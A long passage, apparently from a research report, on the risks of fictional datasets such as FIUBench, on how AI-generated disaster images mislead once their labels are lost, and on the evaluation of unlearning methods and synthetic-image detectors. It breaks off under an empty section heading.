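The same analysis applies to names as to faces. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a certain first name and one in 10,000 has a certain surname. If first names and surnames combine independently, a country of 300 million people will have about 30 people with that full name. Adding an occupation and a town makes a match much less likely, but if the details do fit a real person, readers are more likely to conclude that the profile is about that person.

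At least one invented person in FIUBench shares a name with a real person. The invented woman, whose profile lists obesity and a felony forgery offence, has the same name as a Canadian sports broadcaster. She was born in 1985 and the broadcaster in 1967, so anyone who compared the two would see that they are different people. But FIUBench's questions often include the full name, such as one asking what offence the woman was involved in, so a language model trained on the file could learn to associate the name with forgery without processing the picture.

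An invented phone number can also belong to a real person. FIUBench's developers generated theirs at random with a program called Faker. The number for Gina Silva, the dataset's fictional astronomer, has a suburban Toronto area code and could be a working line. North American phone companies set aside numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199 for fiction, and using those would avoid the problem.

### The real records behind FIUBench

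Ma and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write about "a completely fictitious person", but gave it details from existing datasets. The names, birth dates and medical details came from a healthcare dataset, the addresses from a housing dataset and the criminal histories from New York police data. They took the healthcare and police data from Kaggle, a site where people share datasets.

The police data describe real events. *NYPD Complaint Data Historic* (2023) covers all valid felonies, misdemeanours and violations reported to the New York City Police Department from 2006 to 2019. According to the description of the Kaggle copy, reposted on DagsHub, each record is one criminal complaint and includes the type of crime, the place and time, and demographic details of the victim and suspect. The description does not mention names.

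The profiles that FIUBench's developers published on Hugging Face, another data-sharing site, keep much of this detail. The profile of Edward Webb, a fictional voice actor, lists a complaint number, a police precinct and an assault in public housing that began at 5.40 p.m. on 30 September 2015. If the developers copied the record faithfully, someone reported that assault, and the victim and any suspect were real people.

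The dataset also makes the allegation more serious. A complaint records that someone reported a crime, while FIUBench's questions refer to Webb's "criminal record". The people in the police data may not have been convicted of anything.

The medical details are probably artificial. The hospitals have names such as LLC Logan and Choi Inc, which look as if a program made them up. The addresses also look invented. Webb's address is in Lake Linda, Maine, but its postcode begins with 5, and Maine postcodes begin with 0. This evidence comes from only a few published profiles, so it cannot rule out real details elsewhere in the dataset.

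Someone who downloads the dataset may not learn any of this. The download page, posted by gray311 as *FIUBench*, had a 29-byte README, too short to explain where the records came from. The page also offered a file named CelebA.zip alongside the synthetic faces, which suggests that the download included photographs of real celebrities.

### What the 3.4 per cent check tests

Before LLaVA had any training on the private details, Ma and colleagues asked it the 20 questions that went with each face and counted the private keywords in its answers. It gave 3.4 per cent of the details.

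The low rate is good evidence that LLaVA had not already learned to connect those faces with those details, as an unlearning test requires. Some of the 3.4 per cent may be lucky guesses, since the profiles draw on short lists of common illnesses, medicines and insurance companies. Ma and colleagues could have estimated the effect of guessing by pairing each set of questions with the wrong face and seeing whether the rate changed.

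The check does not test whether the faces belong to real people. If one face belonged to a real teacher and LLaVA recognised her, it might answer with her real name and job. The count would treat those answers as wrong, because FIUBench has paired her face with someone else's details. The check could therefore give a result close to zero even if every face in the dataset were real. It also can't detect that a criminal history came from police files, because a randomly chosen face gives LLaVA no information about that history.

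CLEAR's comparison with CelebA and WebFace has a similar weakness. Dontsov and colleagues compared whole sets of faces, so copying photographs from CelebA would have improved the score. One of the researchers also checked the synthetic data by hand, but nobody can tell by looking whether a face belongs to a real stranger.

### Checks before release

Before publishing a fictional dataset, researchers can search the generator's training photographs for each face in the dataset. They should use several recognition models, since any one can be badly wrong, and inspect the closest pairs by eye. They can then use Scaled Overlap to check whether the dataset as a whole is suspiciously similar to real people.

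Researchers can do this search only if they know which generator made the faces and what it was trained on. Developers of large diffusion models often don't disclose their training data. The FIUBench paper says its faces came from part 4 of a public collection, but file names in the published data refer to part 1, which leaves some doubt about their source. Even a complete search would cover only the training photographs. Finding chance lookalikes would require a database of everyone's face, which would threaten privacy far more than the dataset does.

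Searching the web for each name, alone and with the person's job and town, takes little effort and would have found the Canadian broadcaster. Dataset builders can then replace any name that belongs to a public figure, or to a real person whose other details also match. The search will miss people with little presence online, and it can't guarantee every invented person a unique name, because most believable names already belong to somebody.

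Random recombination means mixing details from different records so that no profile describes one real person. Ma and colleagues paired faces with medical and criminal histories at random, but they appear to have left each police record largely intact, so its date, time, precinct and offence still point to one event. Mixing those fields too and changing the dates would remove most of that connection, although a new combination could still match a real crime by chance. Recombination also does not disguise the faces, because the pictures are unchanged.

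## How fictional images mislead once their context is lost

A picture of invented people and events can still support a false claim. Viewers usually learn that such a picture is fictional from its context, such as the name of the forum, the account that posted it or a notice in the description. Those clues can disappear when someone copies the picture to another site. In a few cases, fact-checkers or police have traced a picture back to its first appearance, making it possible to see who added the false claim and when.

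### The Cascadia earthquake of 2001

In early 2023, members of a Reddit forum for Midjourney users began posting photorealistic images of disasters that never happened. VICE's *People Are Creating Records of Fake Historical Events Using AI* describes a "2001 Great Cascadia 9.1 Earthquake & Tsunami" that supposedly devastated the West Coast of North America, a Soviet "Blue Plague" of the 1970s, and a solar storm that blacked out the United States in July 2012. Each post was a slideshow of the event from several angles, followed by scenes such as press conferences and clean-up work.

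There is no good evidence that the Cascadia pictures deceived anyone. VICE names nobody who believed the earthquake happened, and the people it describes being fooled were fooled by other pictures. The forum was devoted to an image generator, so its readers knew what they were looking at. Most American adults would have remembered a disaster of that size from only 22 years earlier. Someone younger, or from another continent, might be easier to convince, especially since a real but much smaller earthquake struck near Seattle in 2001.

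The picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket also appeared on Reddit first, but when it reached Twitter many users thought it was real. The model Chrissy Teigen told her nearly 13 million followers that she hadn't given it a second thought. Lost context only partly explains why people believed the picture. A pope in a fashionable coat is surprising, but it doesn't contradict what viewers remember, as a tsunami that destroyed the West Coast would.

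The solar storm slideshow would have been easier to misuse than the Cascadia one. Its maker explained in the Reddit comments that it was a "what-if" based on a real solar eruption of 23 July 2012. But the captions read like a news agency's, and one described President Obama addressing the nation on the evening of 17 July. Anyone who copied that picture and its caption would have had a ready-made false report about a real president, without the maker's explanation.

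### A tsunami and a buried child

On 17 August 2024, a YouTube channel that often posts AI-generated tsunamis published a video of a huge wave hitting a shore. The video had the hashtag #ai in its description and carried YouTube's notice for altered or synthetic content. On 5 December, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Northern California, and the authorities issued a tsunami warning that they soon cancelled. The next day a TikTok user posted the video as breaking news, according to *FACT CHECK* (2025) by the Philippine fact-checking organisation VERA Files. That copy drew more than 1.8 million views, and a copy posted on Facebook in January drew over 6,800 reactions and 1,400 shares.

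The caption on these copies said that parts of Northern California were under a tsunami warning after a 7.0-magnitude earthquake, which had been true the day before. The false claim that a giant wave had come ashore came only from pairing the caption with the video. Some viewers seem to have believed it, but one replied from Northern California that it was fake news. The view count doesn't show how many people believed it.

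In a second case, someone posted a short video on 18 November 2024 with images of a boy buried in rubble, saying they were AI-generated and not linking them to any particular disaster. After a magnitude 6.8 earthquake struck Dingri County in Tibet on 7 January 2025, the images circulated with captions about the earthquake and drew tens of thousands of shares, comments and likes. Police in Qinghai province detained a person for inventing the link, according to Newsgd's *Chinese netizen detained for fabricating link between AI-generated 'buried boy images'*.

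Both original posters took roughly the same precautions as a careful dataset builder by inventing the scene and saying it was synthetic. In each case, somebody else added the false claim weeks or months later, after a real disaster that resembled the scene. A person with a stock of generic disaster pictures can wait for a matching event. A dataset's documentation may also be easier to lose than YouTube's notice, because it usually sits in a paper or a separate text file rather than on the same page as the picture.

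Sometimes the only clue that a clip is fictional is the account that posted it. In August 2025, Facebook users shared a video of Manila's elevated Skyway collapsing in an earthquake. VERA Files traced one of the clips, in another *FACT CHECK* (2025), to a TikTok page called "the.worldai", which posts AI-generated material. Viewers could guess from the page that the clip was AI-generated, but people on Facebook saw it without that context.

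The person who makes an image and the person who misleads the public with it can even belong to the same family. In October 2026, a blogger surnamed Qiu posted a picture of a collapsed building in Wutongqiao, a district of Leshan in Sichuan. The Chinese outlet Cover News (封面新闻) reported in *警方辟谣四川五通桥一处楼房垮掉 AI生成图片引发关注* (2026) that police found Qiu's daughter had made the picture with AI and Qiu had posted it to attract traffic. Police imposed an administrative penalty on Qiu.

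### Invented footage of real places

On 26 April 2026, shortly before China's May Day holiday, an AI-generated video showed the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon breaking apart and tourists falling from it. The caption said it was safer to stay at home. Worried visitors phoned the park to ask whether the bridge had collapsed, according to 视界网's *净网专项行动：网警查处2起利用AI工具编造涉张家界景区的谣言案* (2026), a police account carried by a Chongqing broadcaster. The police had by then taken criminal measures against the video's maker, a man surnamed Ma. In November, the Ministry of Public Security listed the case among ten AI rumours from 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026).

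A month after the bridge video, another user published an AI-written article falsely claiming that visitors to the same tourist area had been trapped for an hour in a lift a hundred metres up. It also spread widely and raised public concern about safety, although the police account mentions no picture. The user received administrative detention, a lesser penalty than criminal measures. The bridge video may have seemed more serious because it showed people falling to their deaths, or because it appeared just before a holiday.

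Genuine footage can mislead in the same way. On 17 July 2026, part of a mountainside collapsed in Pengshui, a county in Chongqing, and buried a main road. That day, one user posted a video of the disaster and said it showed a collapse in Xipeng, elsewhere in Chongqing. Another presented rescue footage as the aftermath of an earthquake. Police punished both users, according to *公交车从南沙大桥上冲出”系AI生成的假视频* (2026), a bulletin from 中国互联网联合辟谣平台, China's official rumour-debunking platform.

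In other cases the event is real and only the footage is false. On 2 February 2026, a bridge under construction in Jiangsu province collapsed into the Tongyu River and killed five people. The next day a user of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, posted a video that supposedly showed the collapse. *False* (2026), by the Hong Kong fact-checking project Annie Lab, concluded that someone had probably generated the video from a photograph taken during construction. A local television station in Inner Mongolia used parts of the video in a news segment before deleting its post. Confirming that a bridge had collapsed would not have exposed the video as false, because the collapse was real.

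Captions also add details that no picture could prove. The Quint's *AI Video Shared as Real Visuals of Bridge Collapsing in Indonesia’s Bali* describes a generated clip of people on a collapsing bridge, shared with a Hindi caption saying that 30 to 40 tourists had died. Because the people in the clip were invented, no relative could come forward to say that a supposed victim was alive.

### Photographs of a past that nobody photographed

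News of an invented disaster can be disproved within hours, because people near the supposed site can see that it didn't happen. False historical photographs can't be checked this way. Orsini (2024), in *Fake AI history photos cloud the past*, an article for the news agency AFP, describes widely shared black-and-white pictures of a starving mother and child in the Great Depression and an exhausted soldier in Vietnam. Neither picture accuses anyone, and both illustrate something that happened to many people, but they falsely imply that a photographer was there and recorded these particular people.

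Another picture, supposedly of Orville and Wilbur Wright at the time of their first powered flight, showed two invented men instead. They were blond and fresh-faced and looked nothing like the brothers in archive photographs, in which Orville has a moustache. The aeroplane also had no propeller. A viewer who knew the brothers only by name would have had no reason to doubt the faces.

Marina Amaral, an artist who colours old photographs, told Orsini that these pictures often depict events that are poorly documented or happened too long ago for anyone to photograph. There may then be no genuine photograph to compare with the false one. Amaral fears that people will gradually accept the false pictures as fact and lose trust in real ones, though this is an expert's concern and not a measured effect. In 2024, she and the Dutch historian Jo Hedwig Teeuwisse still believed they could spot the fakes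 by eye, partly from faults such as extra fingers. Teeuwisse expected this to become hard as generators improved.

Jordan Rhone, who used Midjourney to show a film crew staging the 1969 Moon landing, told VICE that he wanted to mock conspiracy theorists. He thought that people who saw their theories illustrated would find them less convincing. Another user replied that the pictures would fuel the theories. Neither offered evidence, and the effect may depend on whether viewers can still tell that the pictures are a joke once they have been shared elsewhere.

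### Invented witnesses and victims

Fictional people can make a fictional scene more believable. In June 2025, an eight-second video showed a motorcyclist falling into a flooded pothole, apparently in Mexico City, while a television reporter in a yellow raincoat looked on. Many internet users took it for a real news broadcast, according to Annie Lab's *False* (2025). The reporter resembled nobody in particular, but her presence suggested that a news organisation had sent someone to the scene and checked what happened there.

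One of the best defences against hoaxes is to check for other witnesses, and forgers could weaken it by inventing them. Nick Waters doubted the Pentagon picture in 2023 partly because nobody else had posted a photograph or an eyewitness account. A forger can now generate several views of the same event, and some tools can keep the same five characters recognisable in all of them. Wu and colleagues add that a forger can use repeated edits to repair conspicuous flaws that would give the picture away, such as a bystander's misshapen hand.

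The buried boy did not exist, but he gave viewers one child to pity in a disaster they otherwise knew through numbers. Using an invented child protected real children from exposure but also made the false caption harder to disprove, because the boy had no family to correct the story and no earlier photographs to identify him.

A fictional role can mislead even when the person is real. Global Times reports that a man surnamed Han used AI to make pictures and videos of himself in a police uniform, with police vehicles and insignia behind him. The pictures misled people about whether he was a police officer, even though he presumably consented to the use of his own face.

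### Invented account holders

Generated faces have a longer history as profile pictures. In late 2019, Facebook removed a network of more than 900 accounts, pages and groups, some of which used AI-generated profile pictures. The network had spent over $9 million on advertisements supporting Donald Trump. In *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) suggest that such faces became popular because a reverse image search may trace a stolen photograph to its real owner, but a newly generated face has no original to find.

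To find out how common the practice was on Twitter, Ricker and colleagues collected 14,989,385 profile pictures from the accounts behind a random 1 per cent of public tweets from 7 to 15 March 2023. They discarded pictures without a sufficiently large face, then used a classifier trained mainly to distinguish faces on the website ThisPersonDoesNotExist from the real photographs in FFHQ. Because Twitter compresses and resizes uploads, which can hide signs of generation, they put the training pictures through Twitter too.

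They found 7,723 accounts with generated faces, or 0.052 per cent. They estimated that 1.4 per cent of these were real faces flagged by mistake and that the classifier had missed about 3 per cent of the fakes it was designed to detect. Correcting for both errors would raise the total only to about 7,800. The study's design creates more uncertainty than these errors. The classifier targeted one family of generators, so it may have missed faces made with diffusion models. The sampling also favoured people who tweet often, and accounts with generated faces were generally less active than others.

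Those accounts also had fewer followers and tended to be newer, and Twitter suspended them more often. Many had been created in bulk shortly before the data collection. Large clusters posted nearly identical messages about giveaways, cryptocurrency and pornography, while other accounts discussed the war in Ukraine, vaccines or elections. Some people may use a generated face only for privacy, but that would not easily explain the bulk creation and repeated messages.

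These figures describe Twitter before the current generators existed, so they are a poor guide to today's numbers. The method of deception is still in use, however. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed seven imaginary journalists that Iranian operatives had created with ChatGPT, a deception that also depended on readers assuming that a name belonged to a real person.

Ricker and colleagues' findings are directly relevant to fictional datasets because the website that supplied faces for many of these accounts also supplied faces for MLLMU-Bench. A fraudster who copied an entry from such a dataset would get a face, name, occupation and home town that already fit together. Copying would save only some effort, since the fraudster could generate the same things separately, but making the people fictional does not prevent this use.

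### Labels that people overlook

A fictional image or video can also mislead viewers while its notice is still attached. In July 2026, a video showed a bus crashing through the railings of the Nansha Bridge in southern China and landing on a pier, where a falling truck then hit it. The official debunking platform pointed out that traffic on the bridge had been normal and that a watermark in the corner showed the video was made with Doubao, a Chinese AI app. The clip of the reporter in Mexico City likewise had the logo of Veo, Google's video generator, in its bottom right corner.

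Viewers may not notice a small logo, and those who do may not know what Veo or Doubao is. A written notice is clearer but easier to hide. Schenk (2025), in *Fact Check*, examined a viral video in which a woman drops a rock on a glass bridge, making it collapse. The description first invited readers to imagine being on the bridge, then said the video was an AI-generated simulation and not real. The fact-checking site Lead Stories still thought the video needed debunking, although Schenk does not identify anyone who believed it.

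In June 2025, researchers at the nonprofit AI Forensics checked how visible AI labels were in the top 30 search results for each of 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*). Only about half of the AI-generated content they found on TikTok carried a label. On Instagram, they found only 13 AI-generated posts, three of which were labelled. TikTok also let users disclose AI content with a hashtag or a line in the description, which viewers might have to expand to read. Instagram's website showed no AI labels.

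Search results can separate a video from its context even if nobody reposts it. Stanusch and colleagues found that accounts devoted wholly or mainly to automated AI content had posted more than 80 per cent of the AI material in TikTok's results. A viewer who opened one of those accounts would see dozens of similar videos and might guess how they were made, but a search for #history would show one of them among videos from other accounts.

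These cases give a biased picture of how often labels fail, because fact-checkers have no reason to write about a labelled video that everyone understood. To learn whether a label protects people who do see it, researchers have to show people the same material with and without the label.

### What people believe after a warning

Psychologists have studied a similar problem with written fiction. In *Learning Facts from Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories that made claims about the real world, some of them false, and then answer general-knowledge questions. Readers picked up wrong answers from the stories, even though they knew the stories were fiction. They also often believed they had known those answers before the experiment.

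In *Learning Errors from Fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio warned some readers that the stories they were about to read might contain errors, but these readers relied on the stories as much as the others did. Simpler stories, which should have left readers more attention for spotting mistakes, did not reduce this reliance either. Asking readers to press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced it but did not eliminate it.

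People in these experiments knew that the plot was invented, but they had no particular reason to doubt a passing remark about geography or science. Similarly, someone who sees a fictional picture of a flood may know that the flood never happened and still come away with a false idea of how high the local river can rise. The experiments used text, so they don't show how strong the effect would be with pictures. They also measured belief in background facts, not in the events of the story.

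In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and warned some of them beforehand that the video was fake. The confession still influenced many viewers' judgements of guilt, including those of some who believed the warning. This casts more doubt on labels than the studies of fiction do, because the warning was about the same claim that people went on to use.

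In the two experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, labels reduced viewers' belief in the claim. The larger effect was 0.25 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, that would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 40th percentile. Many people who saw a label would therefore still believe the claim more strongly than many who saw none.

These results are compatible, because a warning can lower belief on average and still leave a large part of it in place. The questions also differed. Wittenberg and colleagues asked about posts on a social media feed, while Clark and Lewandowsky asked participants to judge a person's guilt.

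The average effect outside the laboratory is probably smaller, because many viewers never see the label. Suppose half of AI-generated posts carry a label, as on TikTok in 2025, and half of viewers notice it. If noticing a label reduces belief by 0.25 standard deviations, the average reduction across all viewers would be about 0.06 standard deviations. For a copy that has lost its label, like the tsunami video on TikTok, the reduction would be zero.

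### Telling art, jokes and misinformation apart

If labels get lost, one option is to try to use software to infer from a post whether its author meant to deceive. *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* (Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) presents S-HArM, a dataset for testing this. It contains 9,576 Reddit and Twitter posts, each with an image and text, divided equally among humour or satire, art, and misinformation.

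The researchers inferred the categories from where and how the posts appeared. Most of the humour and half of the art came from Reddit forums for AI memes or AI pictures. The rest of the art came from a Twitter community for AI artists. All of the misinformation came from Twitter posts that other users had marked as misleading through Community Notes, a feature for adding corrections. The researchers kept only posts whose notes mentioned AI, in order to select AI-generated images. A detector later classified 82 per cent of the dataset's images as synthetic, so some of the others may be real photographs.

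For training, Skoularikis and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to make synthetic versions of real images from Reddit and Twitter posts in the same three categories. They trained classifiers on about 70,000 of these images with their original text. The best classifier correctly sorted 96.6 per cent of a held-out set made the same way, but only 71.6 per cent of the 9,576 posts that people had actually published. Random guessing would have given 33.3 per cent.

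A classifier given only the text scored 65.4 per cent, slightly higher than the 63.8 per cent scored by the best classifier given only the image. Using both worked best. In one example, an image of a carved stone accompanied the text "Ancient stone in Antarctica. Nobody's talking about it. I wonder why." The image alone could be fantasy art, but the text presents it as evidence of something hidden.

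The researchers also tested Llama 3.2, a general vision-language model, without training it for the task, and it scored 50.1 per cent. Its score rose to 62.3 per cent when they told it to choose misinformation if both misinformation and satire seemed plausible, which suggests that it had been labelling many false claims as satire. Asking it to describe the image first raised the score further, to 66.7 per cent. Newer models would probably do better.

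Satire on Twitter was by far the hardest category to recognise. The best of the trained classifiers identified only 13.6 per cent of it (about 59 of 436 posts), compared with 69.6 per cent of the humour on Reddit. Skoularikis and colleagues attribute this to the small number of satirical Twitter posts in the data. All of the misinformation in the training data came from Twitter, compared with only 13 per cent of the humour, so the classifier may have learned to treat the style of a Twitter post as a sign of misinformation. That can't fully explain the result, because the classifier recognised 72.7 per cent of the art on Twitter despite seeing none in training. Satire may also be difficult because it often imitates the claims it mocks.

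The categories have a more serious problem when people repost an image outside its original context. A Community Note records that users found a post misleading, but the image's creator may not have intended to mislead anyone. The tsunami video carried a notice on its original YouTube channel that it was altered or synthetic, but on TikTok the same video was false news. Software that examined only the video would classify both posts the same way and get one of them wrong.

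## Whether findings from fictional data hold for real cases

The classifiers for humour, art and misinformation did much better on material the researchers had generated themselves than on posts people had published. Similarly, a method that works on a dataset of invented people may fail on real ones, since making a dataset harmless does not make it representative. Researchers have examined this problem most closely in machine unlearning, where most tests use invented people.

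### Forgetting invented people

Ma and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on two vision-language models that had learned FIUBench's invented profiles. They also trained a comparison version of each model that had never seen the 20 people to be forgotten. Gradient ascent, which makes the correct answers less likely, removed most of the private details from the smaller model, LLaVA-Phi. But the model then scored 42.5 out of 100 for general usefulness, while its comparison version scored 88.6. The larger model, Llama 3.2 Vision, scored 11.7 after gradient ascent, while its comparison version scored 85.3.

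Training LLaVA-Phi to refuse did less damage but mostly hid the information. Its answers contained 6.9 per cent of the private keywords, less than the 13.3 per cent that the comparison version produced by guessing. Ma and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack, which uses a model's word probabilities to judge whether it has learned an answer. The refusing model scored 64.2 and the comparison version 12.3, which means the refusing model still held much of the information.

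The methods also performed poorly when the forget set contained only four people, 1 per cent of the total. This is discouraging for privacy, since real deletion requests will often concern one person at a time.

Dontsov and colleagues tested 11 methods on CLEAR. A perfect method would have lowered the model's recall of the 20 authors it was meant to forget from 0.35 to 0.19, the score of a model that had never seen them, and left its recall of the other authors at 0.51. Four methods, including gradient ascent, reduced both scores to zero. Several others left both almost unchanged. The best compromise was a method that trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer. It lowered recall of the 20 authors to 0.22, about four fifths of the way to the target, and recall of the others to 0.48. However, a second table in the paper, apparently for the same test, gives 0.28 for the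 20 authors, which is less than halfway.

Results did not even carry over reliably between two kinds of fictional data. With one method, LLMU, the model's recall of the other authors was 0.51 when the data included pictures, but only 0.03 on TOFU's text-only questions.

In PEBench, Xu and colleagues tested six methods of making a model forget people and events. All six stopped the model from naming the 20 forgotten people at least 98.9 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on the other 180 invented people fell from 97.5 per cent to between 3.9 and 21.5 per cent. Events were harder to remove. The methods scored between 0.21 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 means that the model still gives the original description and 1 means that it answers like a model never trained on the event. When the researchers tried to remove people and events together, gradient difference, one of the better methods, succeeded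 for only 55 per cent of the pictures of people. This combined test may be the closest to a real case, because a false news picture often contains both a person and an event.

### Celebrities as a control

These experiments don't show whether the methods can remove information about a real person from a model. MLLMU-Bench doesn't show this either, because Liu and colleagues used its celebrities only to check for side effects. The table shows scores for LLaVA, a vision-language model, before and after the researchers used gradient ascent to remove information about 25 of the 500 invented people.

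| People | Multiple choice | Accuracy of free answers, from 1 to 10 | Fill in the blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, in the forget set | 51.7% → 44.4% | 6.8 → 3.4 | 25.8% → 17.2% |
| Invented, in the retain set | 46.1% → 39.1% | 6.4 → 3.0 | 27.8% → 19.0% |
| Celebrities | 51.8% → 45.6% | 5.5 → 3.4 | 17.4% → 8.7% |

Gradient ascent damaged the model's knowledge of other people almost as much as its knowledge of the people it was meant to forget. Multiple-choice accuracy fell by 7.3 points for the forget set, 7.0 for the retain set and 6.2 for the celebrities. The fill-in-the-blank score for celebrities fell by half, a larger proportion than for either fictional group.

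PEBench suggests instead that knowledge of real people survives unlearning much better. After unlearning, the model could still name 72 to 87 per cent of well-known figures, down from 100 per cent, but at most 21.5 per cent of the invented people it was supposed to remember. The difference may arise because PEBench tests naming, which the model had just learned to get wrong for other people in the same synthetic scenes, while MLLMU-Bench also covers jobs and homes. The two benchmarks therefore leave it unclear whether side effects are worse for knowledge of real or invented people, and neither measures how hard it is to make a model forget a celebrity on purpose.

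### Facts from fine-tuning and from pretraining

A model learns about fictional people through fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on a small dataset. It learns about real people mainly in pretraining, the much longer first stage, which uses text and pictures from the web. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) identifies only two benchmarks designed for removing pretrained knowledge. The others it covers, including TOFU and FIUBench, first train a model on the information it must later forget.

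Facts learned through fine-tuning may be easier to remove because they have few connections to the model's other knowledge. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) argues that many unlearning methods amount to fine-tuning in reverse, so they can undo recent fine-tuning. Knowledge of a real footballer, by contrast, is connected to knowledge of clubs, matches and team-mates that the model should retain.

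Researchers compared unlearning on real faces and landmarks, which the model already knew, with unlearning on fictional ones, which they had taught it by fine-tuning. The model lost its knowledge of the fictional ones much more quickly. This is the most direct evidence that success at unlearning fictional data can overstate success on real people. But the fictional subjects were also the ones the model had learned most recently, so the comparison doesn't show that being fictional made the difference. Researchers could separate the two explanations by fine-tuning a model on real people it had never encountered and then trying to remove that knowledge.

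Repetition also makes facts harder to erase. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), researchers tried to remove facts that appeared either often or rarely in a language model's training data. Afterwards, the model answered fewer than 20 per cent of direct questions correctly in both cases, but it was still about 20 per cent better at reproducing biographies that contained the frequent facts than those that contained the rare ones.

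This suggests that information about celebrities is especially hard to remove from a model. However, most people who want their information removed are not celebrities. A model may memorize details about a private person mentioned on one web page less strongly than details about an invented person covered by 20 training questions. For private people, a fictional benchmark could make unlearning look harder than it is.

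The way a dataset presents its facts also affects unlearning. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) describes experiments in which models were trained on the same facts in different wordings. Unlearning worked better when training included several paraphrases of each fact. It was much harder when a passage mixed facts to forget with facts to keep. Fictional datasets usually put each fact in its own question-and-answer pair, whereas a news article about a real person may mention a dozen other people.

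The method that scores best on fictional data may not be the best one for real people. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compared four unlearning methods with five knowledge-editing methods, which alter particular facts stored in a model. Basic unlearning methods seemed to do better on facts added by fine-tuning, such as those about invented authors, while editing methods seemed to do better on facts learned in pretraining, such as those about real people.

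Some methods may work on both real and fictional data. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) reports that a method effective on pretrained knowledge also removed what models had learned about 20 invented subjects from the TOFU benchmark. The method preserved other knowledge better than the rival methods did.

*PULSE* (2025) includes a test on real celebrities whom the model already recognises well. This solves the problem of artificial knowledge, but researchers who wanted a comparison model that had never seen one of these celebrities would have to repeat pretraining without that person's data.

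### Whether failure on synthetic faces predicts failure on real ones

Dontsov and colleagues defend CLEAR by arguing that if current methods cannot fully erase synthetic faces under controlled conditions, they will do even worse with real ones. Real photographs vary more, and the same person may appear in many places in a model's training data.

If synthetic faces are easier to forget than real ones, a method that fails on them will probably fail on real faces too, but success on them is only weak evidence that it will work on real faces. The faster loss of fine-tuned knowledge reported in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* supports the assumption that synthetic faces are easier. CLEAR does not test this assumption, because none of its tasks require a model to forget a real face. Dontsov and colleagues also acknowledge that their reliance on synthetic data may limit how far the findings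 generalise.

A failure on CLEAR may also have causes that would not apply to real faces. *MMUnlearner* describes unlearning on CLEAR as "highly unpredictable" because the visual features that models learn from it can be unstable. An editing method that does poorly on recently taught facts might do better on pretrained ones. The argument is therefore most convincing for methods that work by reversing fine-tuning, which include most of those tested on CLEAR.

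### Detecting pictures of news events

Detectors of synthetic images look for traces left by the generator, which may be much the same whether the person pictured is real or invented. But detectors also have to work on pictures that have circulated online. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, built RRDataset to test this. It covers war, disasters, politics, public health, religion and work, with 1,000 generated pictures of each. A language model wrote the prompts. The researchers added 6,000 real photographs from news and humanitarian organisations, and 4,000 real and 4,000 generated pictures of everyday life.

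They then sent all 20,000 pictures through social media and messaging services between two and six times. Separately, they re-digitised each picture by scanning or photographing a printout, or by photographing it on a screen or projector. They tested 17 specialised detectors, most of which they had fine-tuned on part of RRDataset, and ten general vision-language models. The table shows the percentage of generated pictures that each of four of these systems detected.

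| System | Original files | After online sharing | After re-digitising |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5 | 92.8 | 64.3 |
| DIRE | 89.7 | 90.3 | 1.4 |
| SAFE | 98.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 79.4 | 69.2 |

The pictures have the same content in every column, so content cannot explain the drops. SAFE was the best of the specialised detectors on the original files, but after online sharing it labelled almost every picture as real. That raised its accuracy on genuine photographs from 88.2 to 98.9 per cent, so anyone checking only for false alarms would have thought it had improved.

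RRDataset also seems to show that people find fakes harder to spot in news pictures. Before any practice, participants caught 64.9 per cent of the generated everyday pictures in their original form, but only 46.2 per cent of the news-like ones. However, different people judged the two sets, and some of the everyday fakes came from much older generators, such as StyleGAN and its predecessor ProGAN, while all the news-like fakes came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. The gap could reflect better generators as much as the subject matter.

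### Generated notices and screenshots

*SynCred-Bench* covers pictures that look like documents or screens. It uses 600 invented claims, which OpenAI's GPT Image 2 rendered as news pages, official notices, chat windows, receipts, charts, exam papers and similar items. It fictionalises sensitive details and includes 450 real images in the same formats to measure false alarms.

False alarms were limited to 5 per cent, because a detector that flags many genuine documents as fake is of little use. Within that limit, 15 vision-language models caught an average of 10.5 per cent of the fakes, and three commercial detectors caught 57.6 per cent. The best vision-language model, Claude Opus 4.6, caught 69.5 per cent, and the best commercial detector, Hive, caught 75.2 per cent. Newer models may do better. Twenty students judged 100 fakes and 100 real images. Individually, they caught 60.2 per cent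 of the fakes but wrongly rejected 35.8 per cent of the real images.

When the vision-language models missed a fake, they often gave its believable appearance as a reason. About two thirds of these explanations mentioned a structured layout or template. Models could make this mistake with a notice from a real or invented school, but *SynCred-Bench* has no matched set of claims about real institutions to show whether they would make it equally often.

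One result seems to conflict with RRDataset. On average, vision-language models from commercial developers detected pictures that looked degraded by online sharing about as often as clean ones. But GPT Image 2 had generated the damage as part of the picture. Real compression discards some of the fine detail that detectors rely on, while a generator prompted for a blurry document produces a new picture with its own traces intact. Generating images that look degraded is therefore a poor substitute for sending a file through a social network.

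Simulated wear can still make a fake more plausible. The same models' detection rate was 11.1 percentage points lower when the picture looked like a photograph of a screen, perhaps because glare and odd angles could explain visible flaws.

### Separating content from compression and new generators

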